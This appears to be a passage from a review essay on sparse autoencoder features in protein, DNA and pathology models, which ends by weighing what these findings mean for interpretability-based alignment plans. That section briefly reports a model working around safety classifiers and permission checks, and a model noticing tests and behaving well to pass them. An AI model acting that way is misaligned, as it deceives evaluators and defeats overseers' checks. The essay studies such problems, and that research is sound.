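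It is also very narrow. The pattern is one of the simplest in biology, and MGPP_PP already resembles collagen, where GPP is a common repeat. Simon and Zou acknowledge that they tried only a few, fairly constrained sequences.

Simon and Zou's three randomly chosen control features had weaker effects, but the pushes may have differed in length, because each feature was raised to multiples of its own highest activation. A feature that never fires strongly would get only a short push. The strengths ranged from zero to twice that maximum, so the upper half of the range exceeded any activation observed on real proteins. They summarised the response as a slope, which gives the average size of the effect but doesn't show whether it was proportional to the push.

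### Zinc fingers from random sequences

Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to produce zinc fingers, a more complicated target, with the same small ESM-2. They trained an SAE on layer 3 and picked features that fire on most annotated zinc fingers. Starting from a random sequence, they raised one of these features at every position, sampled a new amino acid for each position from the model's predictions, and repeated this 100 times. They kept the sequence on which the feature fired most strongly.

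They ran this once for each of 180 combinations of sequence length and steering settings, then searched the results for known zinc finger patterns. Steering with two features gave 24 matches, and steering with one gave 3. The unsteered model, a random feature and a random pair gave none. Training had fixed every decoder direction at length 1, so the random steering vectors were roughly the same size as the real ones. That makes this control fairer than the one in the glycine experiment.

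The pushes were very large, though. The settings multiplied a feature's strength by up to 30 and then added up to 200, so a strength of 1 could become 230, while the strictest threshold for counting a feature as active was 1. The 180 runs cover a wide range of strengths, but the total of 24 doesn't show whether stronger pushes worked better.

The matches also don't prove that ESM-2 has a direction for a whole zinc finger. The most common type holds its zinc atom with two cysteines and two histidines at characteristic spacings. A feature that only made those two amino acids more frequent would produce some matches by chance. Steering with one feature for cysteine and another for histidine would be a useful comparison.

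### Changing a predicted structure

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang steered the activations that ESMFold uses to predict a protein's shape. They chose a feature that tracks hydrophobicity, the tendency of an amino acid to avoid water. Hydrophobic amino acids usually sit in a protein's interior. Lowering the feature by 0.275 in the oxygen-storing protein myoglobin increased the predicted surface area exposed to water by 31.5%, even though ESMFold still received the correct sequence.

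They also report how surface area and hydrophobicity changed with the size of the push. In the table, a higher hydrophobicity score means a more water-avoiding sequence.

| Push along the feature | Change in exposed surface area | Hydrophobicity score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.693 | +113% | −1.64 |
| −0.346 | +137% | −1.96 |
| −0.069 | +128% | −1.86 |
| 0 | 0% | −0.36 |
| +0.069 | 0% | −0.36 |
| +0.208 | −0.2% | −0.06 |
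| +0.346 | +2.4% | 0.66 |
| +0.554 | +3.0% | 1.30 |
| +0.693 | +16.1% | 1.53 |

Pushing the feature further up made the predicted sequence steadily more hydrophobic, which fits the feature's label. The size of a downward push mattered less. The smallest had nearly the full effect, and one ten times as large had slightly less.

The surface area results are harder to reconcile with a feature that represents exposure to water. If pushing the feature down exposes more of the protein, pushing it up should expose less, but the strongest upward push increased the surface area by 16%. Large pushes in either direction may partly disrupt the predicted structure, which usually exposes more of a compact protein. The increases for downward pushes are also much larger than 31.5%, probably because steering in these runs could change the sequence as well as the activations.

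Pushing four other features by the same amounts changed the surface area by less than 1%, so the direction matters, but the test covers only one feature in one protein. Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe trained with labels might achieve the same effect.

### Overwriting RumiFold's memory

*RumiFold* includes a much larger test that doesn't depend on an SAE. The system stores a set of vectors for each residue as it folds a protein, and it attends to this memory when it answers questions about the protein. For each of five functions, the developers averaged the vectors of proteins with the function and subtracted the average for proteins without it. They then added this direction to the memory of about 2,600 proteins that lacked the function.

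When asked what the protein does, the system named the added function for 76% of proteins given the RNA-binding direction, 46% given calcium binding and 9% given ATP binding. A random direction of the same size never added the function. But after steering, the system still listed only 14% to 57% of the functions it had named before, compared with 84% to 89% under a random direction. The intervention claim, as Park and colleagues define it, requires unrelated concepts to stay the same, so this result falls well short of it.

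The developers also changed the memory without making up new activations. When they mutated the residues that carry out each enzyme's reaction, along with their neighbours, the model no longer output "catalytic" for 32% of 1,448 enzymes. Restoring the original memory at those residues, while keeping the mutated sequence, recovered 90% of the lost answers. Restoring the same number of entries elsewhere recovered 3%. The restored vectors came from a real protein, so they are less likely to be far outside the normal range, although the combination of old and new entries is artificial.

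This is strong evidence that the system uses the information stored at those residues. It doesn't show that the information lies along one direction, because the developers replaced entire vectors.

Another of their experiments shows that the information that can be read from a system can differ from the information it uses. Across 369 enzymes, erasing the memory at annotated active sites changed the answer much less than erasing it at the residues the system attended to most. An active site can therefore be a sensible place to look for a function even when the answer depends more on other residues.

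### Cells and DNA

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports steering AIDO.Cell with a dictionary trained on a small collection of blood cells. Raising and lowering features, such as one for defence against viruses, changed predicted gene activity in opposite directions. We would expect this symmetry from a linear feature, but it is a weaker test than whether the changes are proportional to the steering strength. A comparison with random directions of the same length would show how specific the changes are to these features.

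The same work searched for combinations of features that turn one type of immune cell, the CD4+ T cell, into another, the CD8+ T cell. A search for features that produce a given change will tend to find some, so it is more informative to check whether the steered cells also match CD8+ cells on genes the search did not use. Even a match would describe AIDO.Cell rather than living cells, and Kendiukhov's perturbation test on Geneformer shows how far a model can diverge from living cells.

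Feature steering does not appear to have been demonstrated in Evo 2. Brixi and colleagues changed the DNA, for example by scrambling CRISPR repeats, and observed how the features responded. Such experiments show what activates a feature but not whether Evo 2's predictions depend on it. The exon-end feature would allow a simple test. Nearly all human introns begin with GT, so raising the feature in the middle of an exon should make Evo 2 predict G and then T. Raising a control feature that responds to the same base, but not to exon ends, should not have this effect.

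### Steering after the model has finished

Pathology experiments usually change a tile's final embedding, after the foundation model has finished running. Kim and colleagues generated images from altered Virchow2 embeddings. They also changed features to see how a cancer classifier's output shifted, and raised lymphocyte features to see how predicted survival changed.

These experiments show how the generator and the classifiers respond to changes in the embedding, but they can't show whether Virchow2 itself uses the direction. If a classifier is linear, its score (before conversion to a probability) must change in exact proportion to the size of the push, so proportionality wouldn't be evidence about Virchow2. In the survival experiment, the predictor may associate lymphocytes with longer survival even if giving a patient more of them wouldn't help.

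Qin and colleagues passed the generated images back through UNI2-h and then the classifier, which at least tests whether UNI2-h responds to the altered tissue. In one kidney region, increasing the steering strength from 0 to 40% raised the probability of the target class from 0.021 to 0.999. Further increases more than doubled the target feature's activation but could hardly change the probability, which was already near 1.

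In a blinded comparison, pathologists rated images made by changing whole patterns of features as more plausible than both images made by changing a single feature and another baseline in 55 of 60 assessments. This is possibly because raising one feature alone creates a combination that never occurs in real tissue, and the generator was trained only on real tissue. The result is therefore poor evidence that the individual features are the model's natural units.

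Witte and colleagues trained their relapse classifier after removing scanner-related features, so it could learn to use whatever information remained. The experiment tests whether a classifier needs those features to perform well, not whether an existing classifier was using them.

They did include a random control for a different measure, which compares how often similar embeddings share a patient outcome with how often they share a scanning set-up. Removing scanner-related features raised this measure consistently, while removing random features changed it little until about 1,000 were gone. The ranking evidently identifies features that carry scanner information, but removing them didn't always improve prediction. On thinly cut tissue, the classifier scored 0.586 after the largest removal, compared with 0.605 for the original embedding.

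### Unreliable steering in language models

Steering results in language models are a good reason to be cautious about successes on a few examples. Braun reviews evidence that a steering vector with a positive average effect may do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Strong steering can also degrade the text. Braun attributes much of the unreliability to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

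One myoglobin structure and a handful of collagen-like sequences are too little evidence to tell whether protein steering has the same problem. *RumiFold*'s success rates for five functions, which ranged from 9% to 76%, suggest that it might. That range alone doesn't show that ATP binding has a curved representation, because a direction built from averages could also be inaccurate if the proteins in each group differ in other ways.

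Braun also built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. So even reliable steering doesn't show which direction the model itself uses to represent a behaviour.

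## Do different dictionaries and different models find the same features?

Steering can't show which directions a model itself uses, but retraining the dictionary is another check. If an SAE finds those directions, a second SAE that differs only in its random starting values should find them too. In language models, often only about half of the features reliably reappear after retraining.

### Training the dictionary twice

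The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers usually match features by the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions. A common threshold for a match is a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions rarely come that close in a space with many dimensions. In the 512-dimensional model that Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) studied in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, the best match among random directions had an average cosine of about 0.16.

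In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

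Some of the features that didn't recur had convincing descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. Its cosine similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A good label therefore doesn't show that a feature would recur after retraining, which matters for biological dictionaries because labels are usually the main evidence for their features.

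In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. They also compared several sparsity rules, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each feature. All the dictionaries in the table have 16,384 features.

| Sparsity rule | Features active at once | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% of runs |
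|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Training with an L1 penalty gives the most reproducible dictionary but the poorest reconstruction. If this holds for biological models, Simon and Zou's L1 features for ESM-2 should be more reproducible than the Evo 2 features, which come from a BatchTopK SAE with k = 64. However, Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and Simon and Zou's dictionary is 32 times as wide as the ESM-2 layer it was trained on.

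Longer training makes features more stable only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens.

The unstable features mattered less to GPT-2's predictions, and removing them did little damage even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones to allow for how rarely they fire. They also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The nearest equivalent in DNA might be a feature for a short motif, so Evo 2's motif features would be good candidates for a seed test.

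### Features that change within a stable subspace

A feature may fail to reappear in another dictionary because the SAE found nothing real, or because it described the same part of the space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The unstable features of one dictionary spanned a subspace that also accounted well for the unstable features of other dictionaries, even though the individual directions didn't match.

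This subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any set of directions, so the measured overlap is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds 60%. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, a subspace from one run described a second run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own subspace did.

They also built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. So an SAE can find the right plane without finding the right directions in it. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

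Seed stability also doesn't prove that a feature is a natural unit of the model. As with the circle of dates, directions that cover a circle can all have matches in a second set, however we rotate that set. At a matching threshold of 0.7, four evenly spaced directions are enough. Guaranteeing matches in ten dimensions, the size of the subspace that Goodfire found for Evo 2's tree of bacteria, would take more than 100 directions. A dictionary with fewer directions for the tree could look unstable even if the tree were perfectly stable.

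The evidence from biological dictionaries is less direct. Vilars and colleagues trained five SAEs with different seeds for each of their 11 image models, but compared the models' overall scores for cell identities rather than individual features. Rankings from different seeds agreed at 0.83 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Much of that agreement comes from easy comparisons, because the three photograph models ranked last with every seed and the same two pathology models ranked just above them. Random ordering within the remaining groups would still give an average of 0.67.

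These scores could also stay the same even if every feature changed, as long as some group of features still tracked each cell type. Testing the features directly would take little extra work. For example, Simon and Zou already trained 20 SAEs per layer with different settings, and matching features across those SAEs would show whether the features with Swiss-Prot labels recur.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

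Varadi and colleagues' molecular transformer takes small molecules as input in the form of text strings. For example, CC(C)C represents a chain of three carbon atoms with a fourth attached to the middle one. The researchers trained L1 dictionaries of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features on each of the model's six layers. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, they found the closest direction in a larger one and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.9.

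| Layer | Average best cosine, 4,096 to 8,192 features | Recovered | Average best cosine, 2,048 to 8,192 features | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 22.7% | 0.625 | 46.6% |
| 1 | 0.940 | 82.0% | 0.923 | 71.8% |
| 2 | 0.927 | 74.2% | 0.880 | 49.2% |
| 3 | 0.910 | 65.2% | 0.857 | 38.4% |
| 4 | 0.898 | 60.7% | 0.818 | 27.3% |
| 5 | 0.862 | 52.8% | 0.773 | 26.7% |

Varadi and colleagues discuss these results as universality, but the experiment varies the dictionary's size, not its seed. A poor match could therefore come from feature splitting rather than unreliable training. A good match still shows that a feature doesn't depend on one choice of size. The paper's summary emphasises layer 1, where the average is 0.94, and deeper layers, where it is about 0.90 and 55 to 65% of features are recovered. Those figures compare the two larger dictionaries. Between the smallest and the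 largest, layer 5 keeps only about a quarter of its features. Layer 0 also does poorly, perhaps because it has few distinct symbols to represent, which leaves many directions with nothing useful to learn.

Chemistry also allows a test with no close equivalent in proteins, because the same molecule can be written in several ways, depending on which atom comes first. A feature for a chemical group should fire however the molecule is written. Varadi and colleagues took the features active for at least one of two spellings and measured what share were active for both. With the largest dictionary, the share was 0.99 in layer 0 but only 0.22 in layer 5. The model had trained on just one standard spelling per molecule, so unfamiliar input may account for part of the drop. Even so, many deep features seem to depend on the spelling as well as the molecule.

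### Matching features between models

Two models have different coordinate systems and often different widths, so cosine similarity can't be used to compare their features. Researchers instead run both models on the same inputs and check whether two features activate together. This is easier in biology than in language because two ESM models divide a protein into the same amino acids, while two language models may split a sentence into different tokens.

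Shared labels are easier to find, but they are weaker evidence that two models have the same features. The two sizes of ESM-2 that Parsan, Yang and Yang studied both had features for many of the same Swiss-Prot concepts, and the atlas of Geneformer and scGPT contains features for known gene pathways in both models. But two features that each correlate at 0.7 with the same label could have a correlation with each other as low as 2 × 0.7² − 1, or −0.02, if they follow different parts of what the label covers. Researchers could compare Geneformer and scGPT more directly by running the same cells through both models and correlating their features gene by gene. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* links the differences between these models and scFoundation to their training protocols and architectures, which gives some reason to expect an incomplete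 match.

The pathology benchmark also uses labels to compare models, and how much the models share varies widely by tissue. On average, pathology models scored 0.20 higher than photograph models on cells that carry out an organ's main function and 0.18 higher on epithelial cells, but only 0.08 higher on immune cells and 0.02 higher on the cells that line blood vessels. Pathology models also differ from one another. On one pancreatic section, the best feature group in Virchow had a correlation of 0.67 with the islets of hormone-producing cells. The best group in CHIEF, another pathology model, had a correlation of −0.27 because it was active across much of the tissue.

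A comparison of two language models shows how easily a matching study can overstate agreement. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) matches 12,288 features from Mamba-130m with 32,768 from Pythia-70m, a transformer. Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. For each Mamba feature, the researchers found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are "aligned".

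They set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after seeing that the scores ran from 0.234 to 0.412. If two features fire equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each fires on only 52% of the other's tokens. They also had no baseline for chance matches, which matters when each feature has 32,768 candidates. The maximum score is strangely low too, because both models use the same tokenizer, so two features for the same specific word should score close to 1.

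One possible explanation is that the Mamba features aren't very sparse. If some Pythia feature fires on every token, its Jaccard score with a Mamba feature equals the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature fires. A Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens would then score 0.40 whatever it represented. Nagaraj and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of Mamba and Pythia that measured correlations between activations and also found broad alignment. The models may well share many features, but the 99.98% figure adds little to that earlier evidence.

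### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary for several models from the start. For each batch, a universal SAE encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model, and a separate decoder for each model reconstructs that model's activations from the resulting code. Each feature therefore has a separate direction in each model, but training pushes it to have the same meaning in all of them.

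*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Training selects the active features using all four models together half of the time and a single model the other half, so that the dictionary also works with one model. When features were selected using one model at a time, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries and 76.0% for a universal SAE. The shared features' activations were also 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of features trained separately and then matched.

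This is good evidence that the four models can share a dictionary with only slightly worse reconstruction. It is weaker evidence for universality, because the training objective rewards agreement between the models. The dictionary might also omit features that only one model has, since a feature that helps reconstruct all four reduces the training loss more. Such omissions could account for part of the 2.8-point gap in explained variance. Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

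Simon and Zou, Brixi and colleagues, and Vilars and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each biological model. A shared dictionary would suit protein models because their inputs already align. To test universality, researchers could train one on several ESM models, then freeze it and fit only a new encoder and decoder for a model left out of that training. Ognev and colleagues used this method on new language models and came close to the quality of SAEs trained separately for each model. A control with an untrained protein model would show how much of the fit comes from the new encoder and decoder.

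### Does one recipe work in every domain?

The same SAE settings can give very different dictionaries in different domains. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) covers 454 combinations of model and layer across language, vision, protein and genomic models, including GPT-2, the image model DINOv3, the protein model ESM3 and the structure predictor AlphaFold3. With identical settings, almost no features were dead in GPT-2, but 72% were in AlphaFold3. The rate also varied within ESM3, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

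The cause was a constant offset in the activations. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. If a new feature has an encoder weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate, that coordinate contributes −10 to the feature's input, which ordinary variation in the other coordinates can't overcome. ReLU sets the result to zero on every input, so the feature never fires. If the weight is +0.01 instead, the contribution is +10 and the feature fires on every input.

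Simon and colleagues measure the problem by the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where μ holds the average of each coordinate and σ holds how much each one varies. For random starting weights and 100,000 inputs, the share of features that ReLU keeps permanently at zero is about

P = Φ(−4.26/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1 the share is practically zero, and at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%. TopK worsens the problem because on every input it selects the features that the offset favours. In AlphaFold3, 98% of features were dead before training began.

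Subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of dead features to under 5%, and in ESM3 it reduced the initial share from 83% to almost none. A few layers, mainly in protein and genomic models, still had dead features because most of the variation in their activations lay along a small number of directions. On ESM3, a dictionary trained on centred activations also recovered more biological concepts than one four times its size trained on uncentred activations.

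A large difference between two domains' dictionaries may therefore not come from how the models represent features. Not all biological models produce many dead features, since fewer than 1% of the features in Kendiukhov's Geneformer dictionaries were dead. Centring makes comparisons between domains fairer, but it can't show that features take the same form in each, because an SAE returns directions whether or not the model represents features as directions.

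### Do representations converge?

The broadest version of universality is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even between text and image models. Tests usually compare how models arrange a set of inputs, not which features they use. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another.

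*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with a model's width even when two representations are unrelated. Reporting the best match among many pairs of layers also favours deeper models. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which inputs were paired and used the resulting scores to set a new zero point. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

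*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and also ignores exact distances. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores distances too, using the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. More capable models also agreed more on these links. The trend weakened at both the local and global scales when the measures also required distances to match. Models thus seem to converge more on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are.

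Neither result requires shared features. Two models could each place the days of the year on a circle, with the same neighbours for every date, and have no natural one-dimensional features to match.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) argue in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that features nevertheless explain the convergence. They propose that each input has a few attributes, that models represent attributes as directions, and that inputs that share many attributes therefore end up close together. In support, they show that SAE codes often agree more closely between models than the original embeddings do. But they compare similarities between inputs, not individual features. If two models contained the same curve, their SAEs could divide it differently, and nearby inputs would still have similar codes in both.

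High similarity can also arise without learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.612 between them. The same architectures with random weights scored 0.864. Width was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the gap. The untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the models' shared architecture and think that training makes them less similar.

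Matching individual features does better on this kind of untrained-model control, at least between dictionaries for the same model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the large group of stable features almost disappeared. The automatic descriptions could still score well. For biological models, a one-to-one match that disappears when both models are untrained would therefore be much better evidence of universality than a high CKA.

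### An alpha helix in DNA and in protein

Brixi and colleagues found features associated with alpha helices in Evo 2, which takes DNA as input, and Adams and colleagues found such features in ESM-2, which takes amino acids. Because the inputs differ, comparing these features would be a strong test of whether different models learn the same ones, but neither study matched features across the two models.

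Because three bases specify one amino acid, features from Evo 2 and ESM-2 can be compared directly. Researchers could run a bacterial gene through Evo 2, average the model's helix feature over each group of three bases, and compare the result with ESM-2's features on the translated protein. They would have to choose the pair of features on some protein families and test it on others, because Evo 2's 32,768 features and a protein dictionary of 10,240 form over 300 million pairs, and some would match well by chance.

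Amino acid composition is the main confound. If both features responded only to the absence of proline, they would match almost perfectly without either model representing a helix. The comparison should therefore measure agreement among positions with the same amino acid. It should also account for Evo 2 reading only from left to right. Unlike ESM-2, Evo 2 can't use the residues ahead to recognise the start of a helix, so two true helix features should agree better towards the end of a helix than at its beginning.

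## What does this mean for alignment plans that rely on interpretability?

If Evo 2 and ESM-2 shared a feature for alpha helices, the result would also matter to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Several alignment plans depend on reading a model's internal activity, but they differ greatly in which parts of the three hypotheses they require. A monitor for one known concept needs little more than a direction that separates that concept from everything else, while a plan to give a model new goals needs concepts that remain stable as the model learns and that other models preferably share.

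### Four plans and what they need

| Plan | What it needs | If features are curved | If features change with the SAE's seed | If features are particular to one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a model by reading its features | Some features related to the problem, with accurate labels | Weakened, because a label may describe only a piece of a curve | Survives if auditors confirm each finding another way | Survives, with a new dictionary for each model |
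| List every safety-relevant feature | A complete dictionary, and so nearly the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis | Fails with a standard SAE | Fails, because each run gives a different list | Survives, but the work starts again for each model |
| Monitor with linear probes | The reading claim, for the monitored concepts only | Mostly survives | Survives, because probes don't need a dictionary | Survives, with a new probe for each model |
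| Redirect a model's goals | The model's own concept of the new goal, in a stable form that the model uses | Needs steering that follows the curve | Fails if an SAE has to find the concept | Loses the main reason to expect the right concept to be there |

None of these plans needs superposition. Superposition is mainly a reason to use a dictionary instead of reading neurons directly.

Auditing can work even with a mediocre dictionary. Auditors look at which features fire when a model misbehaves, guess at the cause and test the guess by other means, so a wrong label may only waste their time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), describes a trial in which a red team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use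 of interpretability tools. Even unstable features can be useful, because auditors who train several dictionaries get more leads.

A complete list of a model's features would support a much stronger claim, such as "this model has no feature for deceiving its developers". But if the list misses even one feature, that claim could be false. Suppose a model has 20 safety-relevant features and a dictionary finds each one independently with probability 0.9. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

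Actual coverage is probably far lower. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Three of four leading kinds of SAE found only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

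A guarantee would also need a limit on how much the unexplained part of an activation can affect the model's behaviour. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda for deriving such limits from renormalisation, which physicists use to work out which small-scale details they can ignore at larger scales.

Linear probes mostly still work when a representation is curved, because a straight cut can often isolate part of a curve. On the circle of dates, a probe pointing at mid-March with a cut-off of 0.966 fires on dates within 15 degrees on either side, a span of about a month. But no single linear probe can pick out "March or September". Those months lie on opposite sides of the circle, so any straight cut that includes both also includes all the dates between them on one side. A monitor for such a concept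 would need two probes or a nonlinear classifier.

Even a very accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it detects is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, a probe that caught 99% of these cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would be right in only about one of every hundred alarms. Developers would need a second check to separate the real cases from the false alarms.

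The AI researcher John Wentworth has proposed redirecting a model's goals by finding the part of the model that searches for ways to achieve a goal, finding the model's own concept of what people want, and pointing the search at that concept. This plan relies on Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful to almost any system that has to predict it. For example, a litre of air contains over 10²² molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions about it, so very different systems should end up with those two concepts.

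This is a demanding form of universality because the concepts themselves have to match, including the concept of what people want. Physics largely determines what an alpha helix is, so we have good reason to expect two models to represent it similarly. Nothing comparable determines what people want, and people disagree about it themselves. A shared helix feature would be encouraging evidence for natural abstractions in general, but it would tell us little about whether models share a concept of human values.

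Redirecting a goal may also fail if the model represents the goal along a curve. Goodfire demonstrated the problem with a small model that predicts the next image of a car driving in a valley. The model represented the car's position along a curve in its activations. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump to a different place.

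### Biology as a test bed

Kendiukhov, who created the atlas of Geneformer and scGPT features, argued in 2026 that biological models are a good place to develop interpretability methods. Unlike toy networks, they have scientific uses, but they are much smaller than the leading language models. Decades of laboratory work also provide an external standard for checking interpretations, which language models lack.

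Checking features against known biology has already exposed errors that would be hard to spot in text models, such as mistaking ESM-2's proline feature for a helix feature. A method that fails this check deserves less trust in settings where researchers have no answer to look up.

Kendiukhov also wants to audit biological models for their own sake. Evo 2 outputs DNA, so nobody can question it about what it has learned about pathogens, and someone might later be able to draw out dangerous knowledge by training it further. An audit would therefore have to examine the model's internals. Guntoro and colleagues' probes for antibiotic resistance are an early step toward this. The case for such audits holds whether or not the methods transfer to language models.

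Transfer is less certain, partly because biological models have no goals to conceal. Unlike ESM-2, a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. A method's success at finding zinc fingers is little evidence that it could handle this kind of problem. Trials with deliberately planted flaws, like Anthropic's, are a closer match.

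Another limitation is that researchers can only check features against concepts they already know. Biologists have catalogued binding sites, but the most worrying features of an advanced AI may have no accepted name. Kendiukhov recognises this problem. When he traced how features in one Geneformer layer affect later layers, 8 of the 20 most connected features matched no known pathway. Researchers could imitate the search for unnamed concepts by hiding a group of annotations, such as all those for one kind of binding site, from the people and AI agents who label a dictionary, then checking whether any of them rediscover the concept.

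The third problem is that the domains aren't independent. ESM-2, Geneformer and UNI2-h are all transformers, and ESM-2 and Geneformer both learn by predicting hidden parts of their input. Researchers also study all three with the same few kinds of SAE. Agreement between their dictionaries may therefore reflect the models' shared design or the shared SAE methods.

### How much do three domains add?

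A rough calculation shows how little evidence the agreement may provide. Suppose, for illustration, that readable features appear in a domain with probability 0.95 if its models represent most features as single directions, and with probability 0.80 if they don't. The 0.80 is high because an SAE can also split a curved representation into readable features, and dictionaries of untrained language models sometimes get good automatic descriptions.

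Finding readable features in one domain multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If protein, DNA and pathology models were independent tests, success in all three would multiply the odds by

(0.95/0.80)³ ≈ 1.67

Someone who started at 50% should then move to 63%. We can represent dependence by assuming a 50% chance that shared design or tools force all three domains to give the same result, and independence otherwise. The chance of three successes is then 0.904 if the hypothesis is true and 0.656 if it is false, a factor of 1.38.

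| Result | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one domain | 1.19 | 54% |
| Success in three independent domains | 1.67 | 63% |
| Success in three partly dependent domains | 1.38 | 58% |
| Success in three fully dependent domains | 1.19 | 54% |
| Two successes and one failure, all independent | 0.35 | 26% |

A single failure would outweigh the successes, because a failure is four times more probable if the hypothesis is false than if it is true (0.20 against 0.05). With these probabilities, it would take 14 independent successes to multiply the odds of the hypothesis by ten.

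A stricter test in one domain would provide more evidence than repeating the same test in another domain. Suppose researchers looked for features that recur one-to-one across seeds, in both direction and firing, and that are absent from an untrained model. If the probability of finding them were 0.7 under the hypothesis and 0.2 otherwise, finding them once would multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 3.5.

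### Where the laboratories stand

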